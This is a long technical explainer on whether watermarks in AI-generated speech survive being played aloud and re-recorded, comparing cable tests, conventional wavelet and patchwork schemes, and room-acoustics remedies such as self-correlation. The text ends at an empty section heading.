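# Whether watermarks can still identify AI-generated speech after it is played aloud and re-recorded

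## What happens to a watermark when speech is played aloud and recorded again

An audio watermark is a signal hidden in a recording, faint enough that listeners should not notice it but regular enough that a computer program can find it. Researchers proposed the technique in the 1990s to label music with its owner. Developers of synthetic speech now use it to show that a voice came from a machine. For instance, Resemble AI builds a watermark called PerTh into every clip from its open-source speech generator Chatterbox, so a large share of the synthetic speech in circulation is already watermarked, according to *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026).

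An investigator may receive AI-generated speech only after someone has played it through a loudspeaker and someone else has recorded it on a phone. Re-recording leaves the words intact but can destroy the watermark.

### How a watermark works

A watermarking scheme consists of two programs, an embedder and a detector. The embedder takes the original audio and a message and produces marked audio that should sound the same. The detector checks whether a recording contains a mark and, if so, reads the message. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025), a survey and stress test of existing schemes, writes the embedder as E(x, w) = x_w, where x is the original audio, w is a message of N bits and x_w is the marked audio. N is the payload. Some schemes carry no message, and their detectors show only whether a mark is present. Others carry an identifier. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis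 Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026), for example, describes a speech generator that gives each registered user a different string of bits, so that a clip can be traced to the account that requested it.

Spread-spectrum watermarking, one of the older designs, shows how a program can find something that nobody hears. As Tai and Mansour (2019), in *Audio Watermarking over the Air With Modulated Self-Correlation*, set it out, the embedder adds a fixed, noise-like pattern p to the audio x at a low strength η. The recording that reaches the detector is then y = x + ηp + n, where n is whatever noise the audio has picked up on the way. The detector multiplies y by its own copy of the pattern, value by value, and adds up the products:

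⟨y, p⟩ = ⟨x, p⟩ + ⟨n, p⟩ + η‖p‖²

Neither speech nor noise resembles the pattern, so their correlations with it, ⟨x, p⟩ and ⟨n, p⟩, stay close to zero. The pattern multiplied by itself is always positive, so its contribution grows with the length of the audio. If the total passes a threshold, the detector reports a watermark. Detection works only if the pattern has kept enough of its energy and the detector aligns its copy with the right part of the recording. Newer schemes replace the fixed pattern with two neural networks trained together, one to embed the watermark and one to read it, but they can also fail when the audio shifts in time.

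Some early detectors needed the unmarked original for comparison. In *Digital Watermarks for Audio Signals* (1996), Boney, Tewfik and Hamdy had the owner of a piece of music subtract the original from the suspect recording and search the remainder for the watermark. A record label with an archive can do this, but someone who has received a suspicious voice message can't, because the original, if it exists at all, is on the sender's computer. Work on speech therefore concentrates on blind detectors, which need only the recording.

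Boney and colleagues also required a mark to be inaudible, to sit in the audio itself rather than in a file header, and to withstand filtering, compression, noise, cropping and conversion to analog and back. These requirements conflict. Raising η increases the detector's total but also makes the mark easier to hear, a conflict that *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) treats as inherent in existing designs. A larger payload makes it harder to keep the mark both detectable and inaudible, because each bit needs its own stretch of audio. Xiang and Huang (2007), in *Robust Audio Watermarking Against the D/A and A/D Conversions*, embedded about 29 bits per second. Their 32-bit message, together with the 31-bit synchronisation code that the detector used to find the start of the message, took up about 2.2 seconds, which is longer than a speaker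 needs to say "yes, go ahead".

### How researchers measure survival and audibility

Bit accuracy is the share of message bits that the detector reads correctly, and the bit error rate is the share it reads wrongly. Guessing gives 50% of each, so a bit accuracy of 60% is only slightly better than chance. On a 16-bit message, it means nine or ten correct bits, compared with about eight from guessing. Wen and colleagues count a watermark as detected only when bit accuracy passes a fixed threshold, typically close to 100%.

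The false-alarm rate is the share of unmarked audio that a detector wrongly reports as marked. It depends on how many errors the detector allows. Xiang and Huang's program looked for its 31-bit synchronisation code and accepted a match with up to five wrong bits. By their formula, random bits pass this test about once in 10,400 tries. If the start of a mark is unknown, the detector must test many positions. When Tai and Mansour measured false alarms, they scanned some 41 minutes of unmarked audio every five milliseconds, which is nearly half a million tests. An error rate of one in 10,400 would give almost fifty false alarms in that many tests.

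For audibility the oldest measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB). In watermarking, the "noise" is usually the change that the embedder made:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (energy of the original ÷ energy of the change)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a quieter watermark. At 20 dB the mark has a hundredth of the energy of the audio, and at 30 dB a thousandth. The recording industry's international federation, the IFPI, asked for an SNR above 20 dB and a payload above 20 bits per second. But SNR doesn't account for how people hear. Listeners can miss a change beneath a loud sound at a similar pitch and notice the same change in a pause. The objective difference grade (ODG) is designed to account for this. Software with a model of human hearing compares the marked audio with the original and gives a grade from 0, for an imperceptible difference, to −4, for a very annoying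 one. The two measures can give very different results. One of Xiang and Huang's test clips, a drum recording, had an SNR of 21.67 dB, which met the IFPI's requirement, but received an ODG of −3.91. They concluded that SNR is a poor measure of what listeners hear and used ODG to adjust the strength of their marks.

### The analog hole

Re-recording became an engineering problem in the late 1990s, when film studios were preparing for DVD recorders. *Copy Protection for DVD Video* (Bloom, Cox and colleagues, 1999) describes the system that studios, electronics makers and computer companies were then designing. It scrambled the video on the disc and attached two bits that specified whether a recorder could copy it. Scrambling protected the video only until a player decoded it for viewing. The copy-control bits were weaker still, because they sat in the header beside the video, where software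 could strip them, and a player's analog output did not carry them. Anyone who ran a cable from that output to a recorder could make an unrestricted copy. The designers therefore decided to put the same instructions into the picture as a watermark. They invited proposals in July 1997, and eleven companies responded.

The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the trade body of the large studios, used the term "analog hole" in its *Content Protection Status Report II* (2002) for the conversion of protected digital content into analog form, where it loses its protection, and back into an unprotected digital file. The studios wanted a watermark that survived this conversion and a law requiring every analog-to-digital converter to recognise the mark and respond to it. Both were difficult to get. In the summer of 2002, the body that administered DVD copy protection failed to agree on a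 watermark because the choice required unanimity and two directors from the computer industry voted against it, according to the MPAA's *Content Protection Status Report III* (2002).

The music industry faced the trade-off between robustness and inaudibility at about the same time. Its Secure Digital Music Initiative, a forum of more than 200 companies and other organisations, wanted a watermark that would be inaudible on high-resolution equipment and would survive several generations of analog or MP3 copying. Stereophile's *Watermarking* noted that these two aims seemed to conflict.

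### Why synthetic speech makes the hole wider

Speech often passes through the air in ordinary use, whereas people who copied films through the analog hole did so deliberately and lost picture quality. A scam victim hears a cloned voice through a phone's earpiece, a relative plays a voice message on speaker while someone else records it, or a bystander films a television. Poor sound barely reduces the value of such a recording, because an instruction to move money works as well with an echo. Wen and colleagues describe a case in which scammers imitated a chief executive's voice and got an employee to transfer $243,000. *KeyBound* (2026), which presents a watermarking scheme for speech, also mentions fabricated spoken evidence, whose origin may be questioned long after the first playback.

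Metadata cannot identify AI-generated speech after re-recording. The best-known standard for recording where a file came from, C2PA Content Credentials, attaches a signed statement to the file and ties it to the contents with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data. According to *MerkleSpeech* (2026), such hashes generally stop matching when a platform converts the file to another format or sampling rate, unless someone issues a new statement. Re-recording removes the statement altogether, because the phone creates a new file from the sound its microphone picks up. Anything that identifies the speech afterwards must therefore be in the sound itself.

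### One sentence through the chain

Suppose a generator produces a three-second watermarked clip of a cloned voice saying "Please make the transfer before noon". Someone plays the file on a laptop, and a phone across the table records it.

The laptop's digital-to-analog converter turns the file, 144,000 numbers at a sampling rate of 48 kHz, into a varying voltage. It adds a little noise, and the volume setting scales the whole signal, including the watermark. The converter and the phone also run on separate clocks, and consumer clocks can be wrong by up to a few hundred parts per million (ppm), according to Tai and Mansour. A difference of 100 ppm shifts the recording by 4.8 samples every second, so by the end of the sentence the watermark is about 14 samples, or 0.3 milliseconds, from where the detector looks for it. That can disrupt a sample-by-sample comparison, but not one that uses blocks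 of about ten milliseconds.

Next the loudspeaker turns the voltage into sound. Small loudspeakers reproduce very low and very high frequencies weakly or not at all, so if the watermark is near either end of the spectrum, much of it may be lost at this step. In *DeAR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to embed watermarks that would survive re-recording. They simulated the limits of the loudspeaker and microphone with a filter that passed only frequencies from 1 to 4 kHz.

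In a room, the phone picks up speech directly from the loudspeaker and also as reflections (reverberation) from the table, walls and ceiling. These delayed copies of the speech and its watermark overlap, reinforcing each other at some frequencies and cancelling at others, which distorts the watermark's pattern. A fan or a passing car adds noise. Wen and colleagues explain that distance from the loudspeaker makes both the distortion and the noise worse, because the direct sound weakens while the reflections and the noise do not.

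Researchers disagree about whether the microphone contributes to watermark damage. Tai and Mansour leave it out of their model, arguing that its response is flat over the frequencies that matter. Liu and colleagues include it as a cause because recording devices often cut off frequencies outside the speech range to reduce noise. Part of the disagreement may be over which effects to attribute to the microphone and which to the electronics behind it.

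The phone's analog-to-digital converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals, timed by its own clock, and rounds each measurement, which adds a little more noise. Recording starts when somebody presses a button, perhaps halfway through a word, so the detector must find where a message begins.

Finally, the phone's software may suppress background noise and compress the speech for storage or a call. Noise suppression can remove a watermark because the watermark is a faint sound that is not speech. *CRAW* (2026), which presents a watermarking scheme trained to withstand such software, reports that existing watermarks are significantly degraded by denoisers and by neural codecs, which compress audio with a neural network and rebuild it from a compact code. In *KeyBound*'s experiments, highly inaudible watermarks survived the usual distortions but disappeared after a neural network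 rebuilt the speech once. This damage can occur in a file that has never been played aloud, and it can also add to the damage caused by the room.

### Cable and air

Much of the later disagreement arises because researchers tested their watermarks on different parts of this chain. Xiang and Huang ran a cable from a sound card's speaker port to a line-in port, so their signal passed through both converters but not through a loudspeaker, a room or a microphone. This changed its volume, added some noise and stretched it slightly in time. A path through air has all of these effects and adds reverberation, background sound and the limits of the loudspeaker and microphone.

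Recordings made through air also vary with the microphone's distance from the loudspeaker. At five centimetres, the microphone picks up almost only direct sound, while at five metres in an ordinary room, the reflections can be stronger than the direct sound.

| Work | Between playback and recording | Test audio |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and Huang | A cable between sound-card ports | Three music clips and one dialogue, 56 seconds each |
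| Tai and Mansour | Reverberation measured under 12 room conditions and applied in software; also a live demonstration | About 41 minutes of audio |
| Liu and colleagues | Air, 5 cm by default, with a result also reported for 20 cm | 200 music clips |
| Wen and colleagues | Air, at 0.5, 2.5 and 5 m | Five clips for each of nine schemes |

A claim that a watermark "survives re-recording" can refer to any of these set-ups, and success in one is weak evidence of success in another. Liu and colleagues call 20 cm a common re-recording distance. That may be true for someone holding a recorder to a loudspeaker to steal a song, but a phone on a meeting table is usually farther away.

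### Four views

Xiang and Huang argue that conventional signal processing is enough if the embedder hides the message in relative loudness and the detector undoes the change of time scale. Tai and Mansour argue that room acoustics need a separate remedy, a detector designed so that reverberation cannot cancel the watermark. Liu and colleagues argue that a neural network can learn the whole chain if its training includes a good enough simulation of the loudspeaker, room and microphone. Wen and colleagues played and re-recorded the output of nine schemes, and they conclude that nobody should rely on present watermarks once speech has passed through the air.

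## The case that conventional watermarking has already solved the conversion

Xiang and Huang support their case for conventional signal processing with sound card measurements, an embedding rule simple enough to work through by hand, and a cable test in which the detector misread 2 of 3,200 bits.

### An earlier test through air

In *Audio Watermarking Quality Evaluation* (2002), Steinebach, Lang and colleagues played watermarked audio in a real room and re-recorded it. They wanted to add analog playback to StirMark Benchmark for Audio, a set of automated attacks for testing watermarks. One use they had in mind was tracing film piracy. A studio could hide a different number in the soundtrack it sent to each cinema, then read the number from a pirate's camcorder recording to learn which cinema it came from.

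Steinebach and colleagues put a watermark of their own design into classical music, rock, a man's speech, a woman's speech and a noise-like sound. They played the files through a pair of studio loudspeakers and recorded them with four microphones at eight distances, from 5 cm to more than 4 m. With a professional vocal microphone, the detector found the watermark in the classical music and the noise-like sound at all eight distances. It found the watermark at seven distances for rock, five for the man's speech and three for the woman's. They suspect that speech did worse because its gaps contain no sound to carry a watermark.

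Results also depended on the microphone, though not in proportion to its price. On one test signal, a cheap computer microphone worked at all eight distances, while another inexpensive model worked at three. Failures did not simply increase with distance either. Detection of the watermark in the man's speech failed at 5 cm but succeeded at 1.8 m, and in rock music it failed at 3 m but succeeded beyond 4 m. This pattern suggests that several recordings were close to the limit of detection, where a repeat might have given the opposite result. It is hard to be sure, because the team reported only whether the detector succeeded, without bit error rates, and did not explain how the watermark worked.

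Steinebach and colleagues concluded that designers could make a watermark robust enough to survive playback and re-recording. They listed what a simulation of this process would need to include: noise and rounding in the converters, the amplifiers, the frequency responses of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the room's reverberation and background noise. Xiang and Huang considered this kind of list too general to guide a design. They measured the effects of the converters alone, leaving out the loudspeaker, room and microphone.

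### What a sound card does to a recording

Xiang and Huang played audio files at nine sampling rates, from 8 to 128 kHz, through five sound cards and recorded the signal over a cable, with the same card or another one. They then compared the number of samples in the recording with the number in the original. A journal version of the work, *Audio watermarking robust against D/A and A/D conversions* (Xiang, 2011), reports a gain of 102 samples on the Audio 2000 card, a figure missing from the earlier paper.

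| Sound card | Samples gained or lost in 10 s at 8 kHz | Samples gained or lost in 10 s at 44.1 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Sound Blaster Live 5.1 (consumer) | −1 | −6 |
| Realtek AC'97 | +5 | +4 |
| Audio 2000 PCI | +102 | 0 |
| Studio Pro 7.1 (professional) | −70 | 0 |
| SoundMAX | +1 | +2 |

The error grew steadily with time. The professional card that lost 70 samples in 10 seconds lost 350 in 50 seconds. A single number therefore describes the stretch for a given card and sampling rate, and a detector can use it to correct the whole recording.

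The changes are also small. Six samples out of 441,000 is 0.0014%, and the largest change in the table, 102 samples out of 80,000, is 0.13%. Xiang and Huang give a limit of 0.5% for all the cards and sampling rates they tried, about four times as much. Their range covers only lengthening, although some of their cards shortened the audio. Xiang later corrected the range to −0.5% to +0.5%.

Loudness varied much more. The recording could have anything from half to twice the original amplitude, depending on the playback volume and the sound card. To measure the noise, Xiang matched the recording to the original in loudness and length and then compared the two. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 15 and 30 dB. The watermarks in the same article had ratios of about 21 to 30 dB, so in some cases the conversion added at least as much disturbance as the watermark. Without the correction for length,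 the ratio fell quickly as the recording went on, because its samples drifted further out of alignment with the original.

Xiang and Huang combine these effects in one equation:

f′(i) = λ · f(i/α) + η

Here f is the marked audio, f′ is the recording, i is the sample number, λ is the change in loudness (between 0.5 and 2) and η is the added noise. The stretch is α, and the 0.5% limit applies to the difference between α and 1. If α is 1.001, the recording has 1,001 samples for every 1,000 in the original, so its sample 1,001 comes from the original's sample 1,000. Where i/α is not a whole number, the value comes from the nearest samples on either side.

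The equation uses the same λ at every moment and frequency. It also treats each recorded value as a single point in the original plus noise, so it cannot describe an echo. It suits a clean cable well, but for a loudspeaker in a room it omits half of what Steinebach's team had listed.

### Storing a bit in relative loudness

A watermark that depends on absolute values does not survive a change of volume. Suppose an embedder stores a bit by making the energy of a short passage an even or odd number. A passage with an energy of 10 stands for one bit value, but if a lower volume reduces its energy to 5, it stands for the other. Xiang and Huang avoid this by comparing neighbouring passages.

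The method begins with a discrete wavelet transform, which splits audio into a smooth low-frequency part and a detailed high-frequency part, each with half as many numbers, called coefficients, as the original. It then splits each new low-frequency part the same way, for six splits in total. In the lowest band, each coefficient represents 64 samples of audio. At a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz, this band runs from zero to about 345 Hz. The method uses this band because added noise and compression do relatively little damage there, although a filter that removed frequencies below 200 Hz erased the mark.

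Eight neighbouring coefficients form a group, and three neighbouring groups carry one bit. The embedder calculates an "energy" for each group by adding up the absolute values of its coefficients. It sorts the three results into E_max, E_med and E_min and finds the gaps between them:

A = E_max − E_med

B = E_med − E_min

If the upper gap A is larger than the lower gap B, the three groups hold a 1. If B is larger, they hold a 0. To protect the bit against noise, the embedder makes one gap exceed the other by at least a margin S:

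S = d × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃) ÷ 3

The strength factor d sets the margin as a fraction of the average energy. If the audio already has the right gaps, the embedder leaves it alone. Otherwise, to write a 1, it amplifies the loudest and quietest groups by a fraction r and reduces the middle group by the same fraction:

r = (S − A + B) ÷ (E_max + 2E_med + E_min)

The denominator follows from the definition of the gaps. Because A − B equals E_max − 2E_med + E_min, this adjustment increases A − B by r times the denominator, which is the amount missing. To write a 0, the embedder makes the opposite adjustment and replaces the numerator with S + A − B.

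Suppose three groups have energies of 10, 8 and 5, and the strength factor is 0.15. The margin is then 0.15 × 23 ÷ 3 = 1.15. The upper gap, A, is 2 and the lower gap, B, is 3, so the audio is already closer to a 0 than a 1. To write a 1, the embedder must raise A − B from −1 to 1.15, an increase of 2.15. Dividing by 10 + 16 + 5 = 31 gives r = 0.069, so the outer energies rise by about 7% to 10.69 and 5.35, and the middle one falls by the same percentage to 7.45. The gaps are now 3.25 and 2.10, which differ by the required 1.15. Writing a 0 would have needed a change of only 0.5%, because A − B was already close to the required −1.15.

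Playing the clip at half volume lowers the energies to 5.35, 3.72 and 2.67, and the gaps to 1.62 and 1.05. The upper gap is still larger, so the detector still reads a 1. It doesn't need the original audio or the playback volume.

Noise is more likely to flip a bit at low volume, because the margin shrinks with the volume. At half volume the gaps differ by only 0.575. If noise adds 0.3 to the middle group, the upper gap falls and the lower gap rises by that amount, so the detector reads a 0. At full volume, the same noise would have left the bit intact. Turning down the playback is therefore harmless only if the noise falls with it, but the recording device's noise stays the same.

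The method also has trouble with steady sounds. Suppose the energies are 10, 9.9 and 9.8. A strength factor of 0.15 asks for a margin of about 1.49, and the adjustment for a 1 gives 10.38, 9.53 and 10.17. The middle group has become the quietest. When the detector sorts the groups again, it finds an upper gap of 0.21 and a lower gap of 0.64, and reads a 0. To prevent this, Xiang and Huang limit the margin for a 1 to

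S ≤ 2E_med × (E_max − E_min) ÷ (E_med + E_min)

and derive a similar limit for a 0. In this example the limit is 0.20, far below the margin that the strength factor asks for. Where neighbouring groups are almost equally loud, the embedder has to accept a weak mark.

Within these limits, Xiang and Huang want d to be as large as listeners will tolerate. Their program estimates the audible damage and lowers d when the estimate is too high, but the drum and dialogue clips still scored near the bottom of the scale.

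The idea of comparing three neighbouring passages came from *Robust and high-quality time-domain audio watermarking based on low-frequency amplitude modification* (Lie and Chang, 2006), which stored bits in the relative amplitudes of groups of waveform samples. Moving the comparison to low-frequency wavelet coefficients made it more resistant to noise. It also made embedding faster, because the formula for r gives the right adjustment in one step, while the earlier method needed repeated trials.

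### Finding the message and undoing the stretch

In Xiang and Huang's scheme, each bit takes up 3 × 8 × 64 = 1,536 samples, which gives 44,100 ÷ 1,536 = 28.7 bits per second at 44.1 kHz. Each 31-bit synchronisation code and the 32-bit message after it together occupy 96,768 samples, or 2.2 seconds. The code takes almost half of this capacity, which leaves 14.6 bits per second for the message. If synchronisation bits do not count towards the 20 bits per second that the recording industry asked for, the scheme falls short.

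The detector searches the recording position by position for the code, a fixed, random-looking pattern. Wavelets reduce the computation this requires, because moving 64 samples along the audio moves the coefficients by one place and lets the detector reuse earlier calculations. Gomes, Gómez and Moreau (2001) had already used known patterns, called training sequences, in *Resynchronization methods for audio watermarking* to counter pirates who deliberately shifted audio to hide a mark from the detector.

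Two successive codes also show how far the recording has stretched. In the marked file, the message between them occupies N = 32 × 1,536 = 49,152 samples. The detector counts the samples between the same two codes in the recording, N′, and divides:

α = N′ ÷ N

Suppose a recording has shrunk by the same proportion as the professional sound card's at 8 kHz. The detector then counts 49,109 samples, 43 too few, and α is 0.999125. To rebuild the audio at its original length, the detector works out where each sample ought to come from. Sample 20,000 should come from position 20,000 × 0.999125 = 19,982.5, halfway between two recorded samples, so the detector takes their average. In general, it calculates

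f″(i) = (1 − β) · f′(⌊αi⌋) + β · f′(⌊αi⌋ + 1)

where ⌊αi⌋ is αi rounded down to a whole number and β is the remainder. This is linear interpolation. Xiang and Huang tried more elaborate formulas and got similar results.

The detector has to read the codes before it can correct the stretch, so the procedure is partly circular. It works because the stretch is small. A code is 47,616 samples long. At 0.13%, the largest change in the sound-card table, the last bit of the code is about 61 samples out of place, roughly an eighth of a 512-sample group. At the stated limit of 0.5%, it would be 238 samples out of place, nearly half a group, and the detector might well misread it.

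To handle larger changes in duration, Xiang and Huang point to *Wavelet-based Audio Watermarking Techniques*, in which Kim, Lee and Lee repeat each bit of the code three times, so that 101 becomes 111000111. Xiang and Huang report that this withstood changes of 4% in duration, though it would also make the code three times as long.

A speech clip must last at least 3.3 seconds for the detector to measure the stretch, because the detector needs two codes with a message between them, a total of 94 bits. A three-second clip such as "Please make the transfer before noon" can hold one complete code and message but not the second code. A recording that starts at an arbitrary moment in a longer speech may have to last 4.4 seconds to include one unbroken code and message.

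### The cable test

Xiang and Huang tested the scheme on a march, a drum recording, a flute recording and an everyday dialogue. Each 56-second clip carried 25 codes and 25 messages, for a total of 800 message bits. They played the clips through the Sound Blaster card at 44.1 kHz and recorded them over the cable. Then they read the messages in three ways: without the codes, with the codes to find each message, and with both the codes and the correction for stretch.

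| Clip | Wrong bits without codes | Wrong bits with codes | Wrong bits with codes and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 137 | 0 | 0 |
| Drum | 174 | 4 | 0 |
| Flute | 191 | 7 | 2 |
| Dialogue | 34 | 2 | 0 |
| All four (of 3,200 bits) | 536 (16.75%) | 13 (0.41%) | 2 (0.06%) |

The paper reports an average of 0.44% with codes alone, but its own counts give 0.41%. With rescaling, at least 98 of the 100 messages came through without error. This is a very good result for a blind detector and supports the claim that the model accounts for every effect a clean cable has on this watermark.

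However, the test was less demanding for the timing remedy than for the loudness remedy. At 44.1 kHz, the Sound Blaster loses six samples in 10 seconds, or between one and two over the length of a code and its message. After 56 seconds without correction, the drift is only about 34 samples, less than 7% of a group. Much of the 16.75% error rate may therefore come from a wrong starting point. Rescaling removed 11 of the 13 remaining errors, but there was very little stretch to correct. Playing a watermarked file at 8 kHz through the card that gained 102 samples would have been a harder test, but neither paper reports one.

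The strength of the mark also affected the results. Of the four clips, the flute had the quietest mark relative to its audio and the most errors in every column. The dialogue had the strongest mark and by far the fewest errors without codes, so its result is only weak evidence that speech is an easy carrier.

Xiang and Huang compared their scheme with four earlier ones. Three carried between 8.5 and 49 bits per second, with error rates over the cable of about 1.3%, 2% (Lie and Chang's waveform method) and 3.6%. The fourth carried 172 bits per second, and the detector could not read it at all. That scheme, which Huang had helped to design, also used synchronisation codes and low-frequency wavelet coefficients, so these two features are not enough by themselves. The paper describes all four schemes as reimplemented for the test, yet some entries for other kinds of damage read "not mentioned",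 which suggests that part of the table came from the original publications. The schemes also carried different payloads, and the comparison does not show that their marks were equally audible.

The mark also withstood ordinary digital processing. Xiang and Huang found no errors after MP3 compression at 32 kilobits per second, resampling to 8 kHz, or volume changes from 10% to 150%. The mark survived most of the StirMark attacks, but failed when they replaced scattered samples with copies of others or swapped parts of the spectrum. The method tolerates volume changes only if all three groups become louder or quieter together, and these attacks changed the groups' relative energies, raising the error rate to about 20% or more.

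Xiang and Huang did not test a path through air and left other analog channels to future work. Xiang distinguishes a clean analog line from a path with echoes and other interference, and intends the scheme for the clean line. To handle microphone recordings, Xiang writes, a designer would have to consider the microphone's characteristics and the background noise. Xiang also calls the test set limited. The article reprints the 2007 error counts, so it extends the argument but is not an independent replication.

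### Watermarks that ignore the time scale

Some designers tried to avoid resynchronisation by storing the message in a property that stretching does not change. One is the recording's histogram, which counts how many samples fall into each range of amplitude. If 1,000 samples fall into one range and 500 into the next, stretching the audio by 0.5% gives about 1,005 and 502. The ratio remains two to one, regardless of when the samples occur. An embedder can store a bit by changing this ratio, and it can define the ranges relative to the average amplitude so that changing the volume does not affect the ratio either.

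In principle, this handles both the change of volume and the stretch, but it did worse than synchronisation codes when tested. Xiang, who had helped to develop two histogram schemes, included both in the cable comparison. One carried about 3 bits per second and failed. The other carried 1.5 bits per second and had an error rate of about 7.5%. Noise probably caused the errors by moving samples from one amplitude range to another. At 1.5 bits per second, a 32-bit message would also take more than 21 seconds of speech.

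Patchwork methods are closer to the comparison of neighbouring groups, and Xiang regards the three-group rule as a variant of them. The embedder chooses two sets of frequency coefficients, called patches, and slightly changes the difference between them, which the detector then reads by comparing the patches. This protects the message against changes of volume, but stretching the audio shifts its frequencies and so moves the patches. *Patchwork-based audio watermarking method robust to de-synchronization attacks* (Xiang, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2014) therefore adds synchronisation bits. The detector works out the stretch from the positions of these bits, rescales the audio and then reads the message, much as the wavelet scheme does.

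*Patchwork-Based Audio Watermarking Robust Against De-Synchronization and Recapturing Attacks* (Liu, Huang and Huang, 2019) uses logarithms to adapt the patchwork approach to re-recording. A change of volume multiplies every coefficient c by λ, and because log(λc) = log λ + log c, it adds the same amount to the average logarithm of each patch. That amount cancels when the detector subtracts one average from the other. The paper reports an error rate 7% below that of the best earlier method. Yet its authors, who include Jiwu Huang from the 2007 scheme, describe robustness to re-recording and desynchronisation as "still a challenging issue". An undated University of Rochester project page, *Desynchronization Resilient Audio Watermarks for Analog Playback*, likewise calls small differences in sampling rate a key challenge. Both descriptions suggest that the cable test had not settled the problem.

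### Conventional watermarks through air

Later tests through air support the conventional approach more strongly. In *Audio Watermarking Algorithm for Tracing the Re-recorded Audio Source*, Liu, Zhao and Jin (2021) embedded a watermark in 200 speech clips and re-recorded them with a Sony recorder and two phones. The detector misread 4% of the bits. Two earlier watermarks, one designed to resynchronise after analog playback, had error rates of 12% and 18% in the same test. The new watermark was also fairly quiet, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 29 dB, and fourteen listeners rated it between imperceptible and perceptible-but-not-harsh.

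Unlike the 2007 scheme, Liu, Zhao and Jin's design puts the watermark in the middle frequencies, because re-recording weakened them less. In an example clip, it reduced low-frequency energy by a factor of between 1.4 and 5.3, depending on the passage, but middle-frequency energy by a factor of no more than 1.4. The lowest band suited watermarks sent over a cable, where noise was the main threat, but it is a poor choice if the loudspeaker hardly reproduces it.

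The scheme does give up the protection against changes of volume. It stores each bit by rounding an average logarithm to the nearest of a set of steps 0.8 apart, with neighbouring steps representing opposite bits. By the published formula, halving the volume would move this average by 1, enough to flip every bit. In tests on 240 recordings, the average moved by about 0.5 at most, so the recordings evidently came back at close to their original loudness, which isn't guaranteed when a bystander records the speech on a phone.

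*A novel audio watermarking algorithm robust against recapturing attacks* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2022) returns to comparing three neighbouring passages. The algorithm calculates a logarithmic measure of each passage's energy. The bit is a 0 if the middle passage's value lies between those of its neighbours, and a 1 if it is the highest or lowest of the three. In a preliminary test with 100 clips and four recording devices, the order of the three values almost always stayed the same after re-recording.

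They then tested the full scheme on 500 ten-second clips of music and speech, with 44 synchronisation bits and 56 message bits in every four seconds. After re-recording in a quiet room, the error rate was 4%, compared with 17% to 26% for four other conventional schemes. When they also changed the duration of the recording by 10%, twenty times the limit for sound cards, the error rate rose to between 8% and 10%. Wen and colleagues also say that methods combining time and frequency information strongly resist time-scaling and resampling.

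An error rate of 4% is still more than sixty times the rate over the cable. If errors fall independently, a 32-bit message arrives intact about 27% of the time and a 56-bit message about 10% of the time, so either would need error-correcting bits and therefore more speech. For synchronisation, the 2022 scheme by He and colleagues accepts a 44-bit code with up to 21 wrong bits, a test that random bits would pass about 44% of the time. Unless the number is a misprint, the code can't have been how the detector found the start of the message.

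Zhenghui Liu was on the teams behind all three schemes built for re-recording. In the 2021 and 2022 papers, the teams tested the rival methods themselves. Neither paper gives the distance between the loudspeaker and the recorder.

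## The case that the room needs its own remedy

Xiang and Huang model a cable as multiplying the whole signal by one number, the change in loudness, but a room multiplies each frequency by a different number, sometimes a negative one. Engineers who design watermarks for the path from loudspeaker to microphone argue that this makes ordinary spread-spectrum detection fail, even when the detector is given the exact point where the mark begins. Several of them avoid the problem by comparing one part of the recording with another that the room has changed in the same way.

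Much of this work was meant for "second-screen" apps, in which a phone picks up the sound of a television programme and displays related material. An app that misses one mark can wait for the next, but someone checking a voice message has no audio beyond the message itself.

### How a room cancels a watermark

Tai and Mansour, who developed their system at Amazon, describe the path through air as a filter plus noise:

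y(t) = Σ h(τ) · x̃(t − τ) + n(t)

Here x̃ is the marked audio, y is the recording and n is the noise. The impulse response h gives the strength of the sound that arrives after each delay τ, first the direct sound and then the reflections.

The effect on a watermark is easier to see one frequency at a time. The system cuts the audio into short blocks and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes each block as a sum of cosine waves, with one coefficient for each frequency k. If the room changes slowly compared with the length of a block, each recorded coefficient is roughly

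y_k = α_k · x̃_k + n_k

where α_k is the room's effect at that frequency. A reflection that travels 17 centimetres farther than the direct sound arrives half a millisecond later. At 1 kHz that is half a cycle, so the reflection works against the direct sound, while at 2 kHz it is a full cycle and the two reinforce each other. Where opposing reflections are stronger than the direct sound, α_k becomes negative.

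When an ordinary spread-spectrum detector correlates a recording made in a room with its own copy of the mark, w, the mark contributes

η · Σ α_k · w_k²

to the total, where η is its strength. Without the room, every term would be positive. With it, the negative terms cancel the positive ones.

Suppose a mark consists of four numbers, (1, 1, 1, 1), and the room multiplies them by (1, −1, 1, −1). The mark then arrives as (1, −1, 1, −1). Its correlation with the detector's copy of the original is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the detector finds nothing, even though the mark has kept all its energy. A stronger mark would not help, because the correlation would still be zero.

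Now suppose the embedder put the same mark into two successive blocks. Both arrive as (1, −1, 1, −1), and multiplying them term by term and adding the results gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The detector doesn't need an estimate of the room's effect, because each α_k is squared in the product, and the square is never negative. Tai and Mansour call this operation self-correlation.

Tai and Mansour say that α_k typically changes sign from one frequency to another. But few coefficients should change sign close to the loudspeaker, where direct sound dominates, so an ordinary detector may work well there and fail across the room.

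### Measuring the room instead

A detector could also estimate the room's filter and undo it before looking for the mark. *Toward robustness of audio watermarking systems to acoustic channels* (Wolff, Bams and Siclet, 2010) took this approach for watermarks that carry a lot of data. Wireless receivers do much the same thing, using a known "pilot" signal at the start of each transmission to measure the channel.

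Tai and Mansour accept that this would give the best detection, but they rejected it because it needs exact synchronisation and a lot of computation, which delays the result. The delay matters for a device that has to respond at once, but much less for an investigator, who could leave a computer to process a saved recording overnight.

Weakening the mark also affects self-correlation more than it affects an ordinary detector. An ordinary detector multiplies a noisy recording by a clean copy of the mark, whereas self-correlation multiplies two noisy recordings together. The mark's contribution to self-correlation therefore depends on the square of its strength, so halving the strength cuts the contribution to a quarter, compared with a half for the ordinary detector. Tai and Mansour suggest a longer or stronger mark, but short speech clips limit the mark's length, and listeners may hear a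 mark that is too strong.

### Tai and Mansour's system step by step

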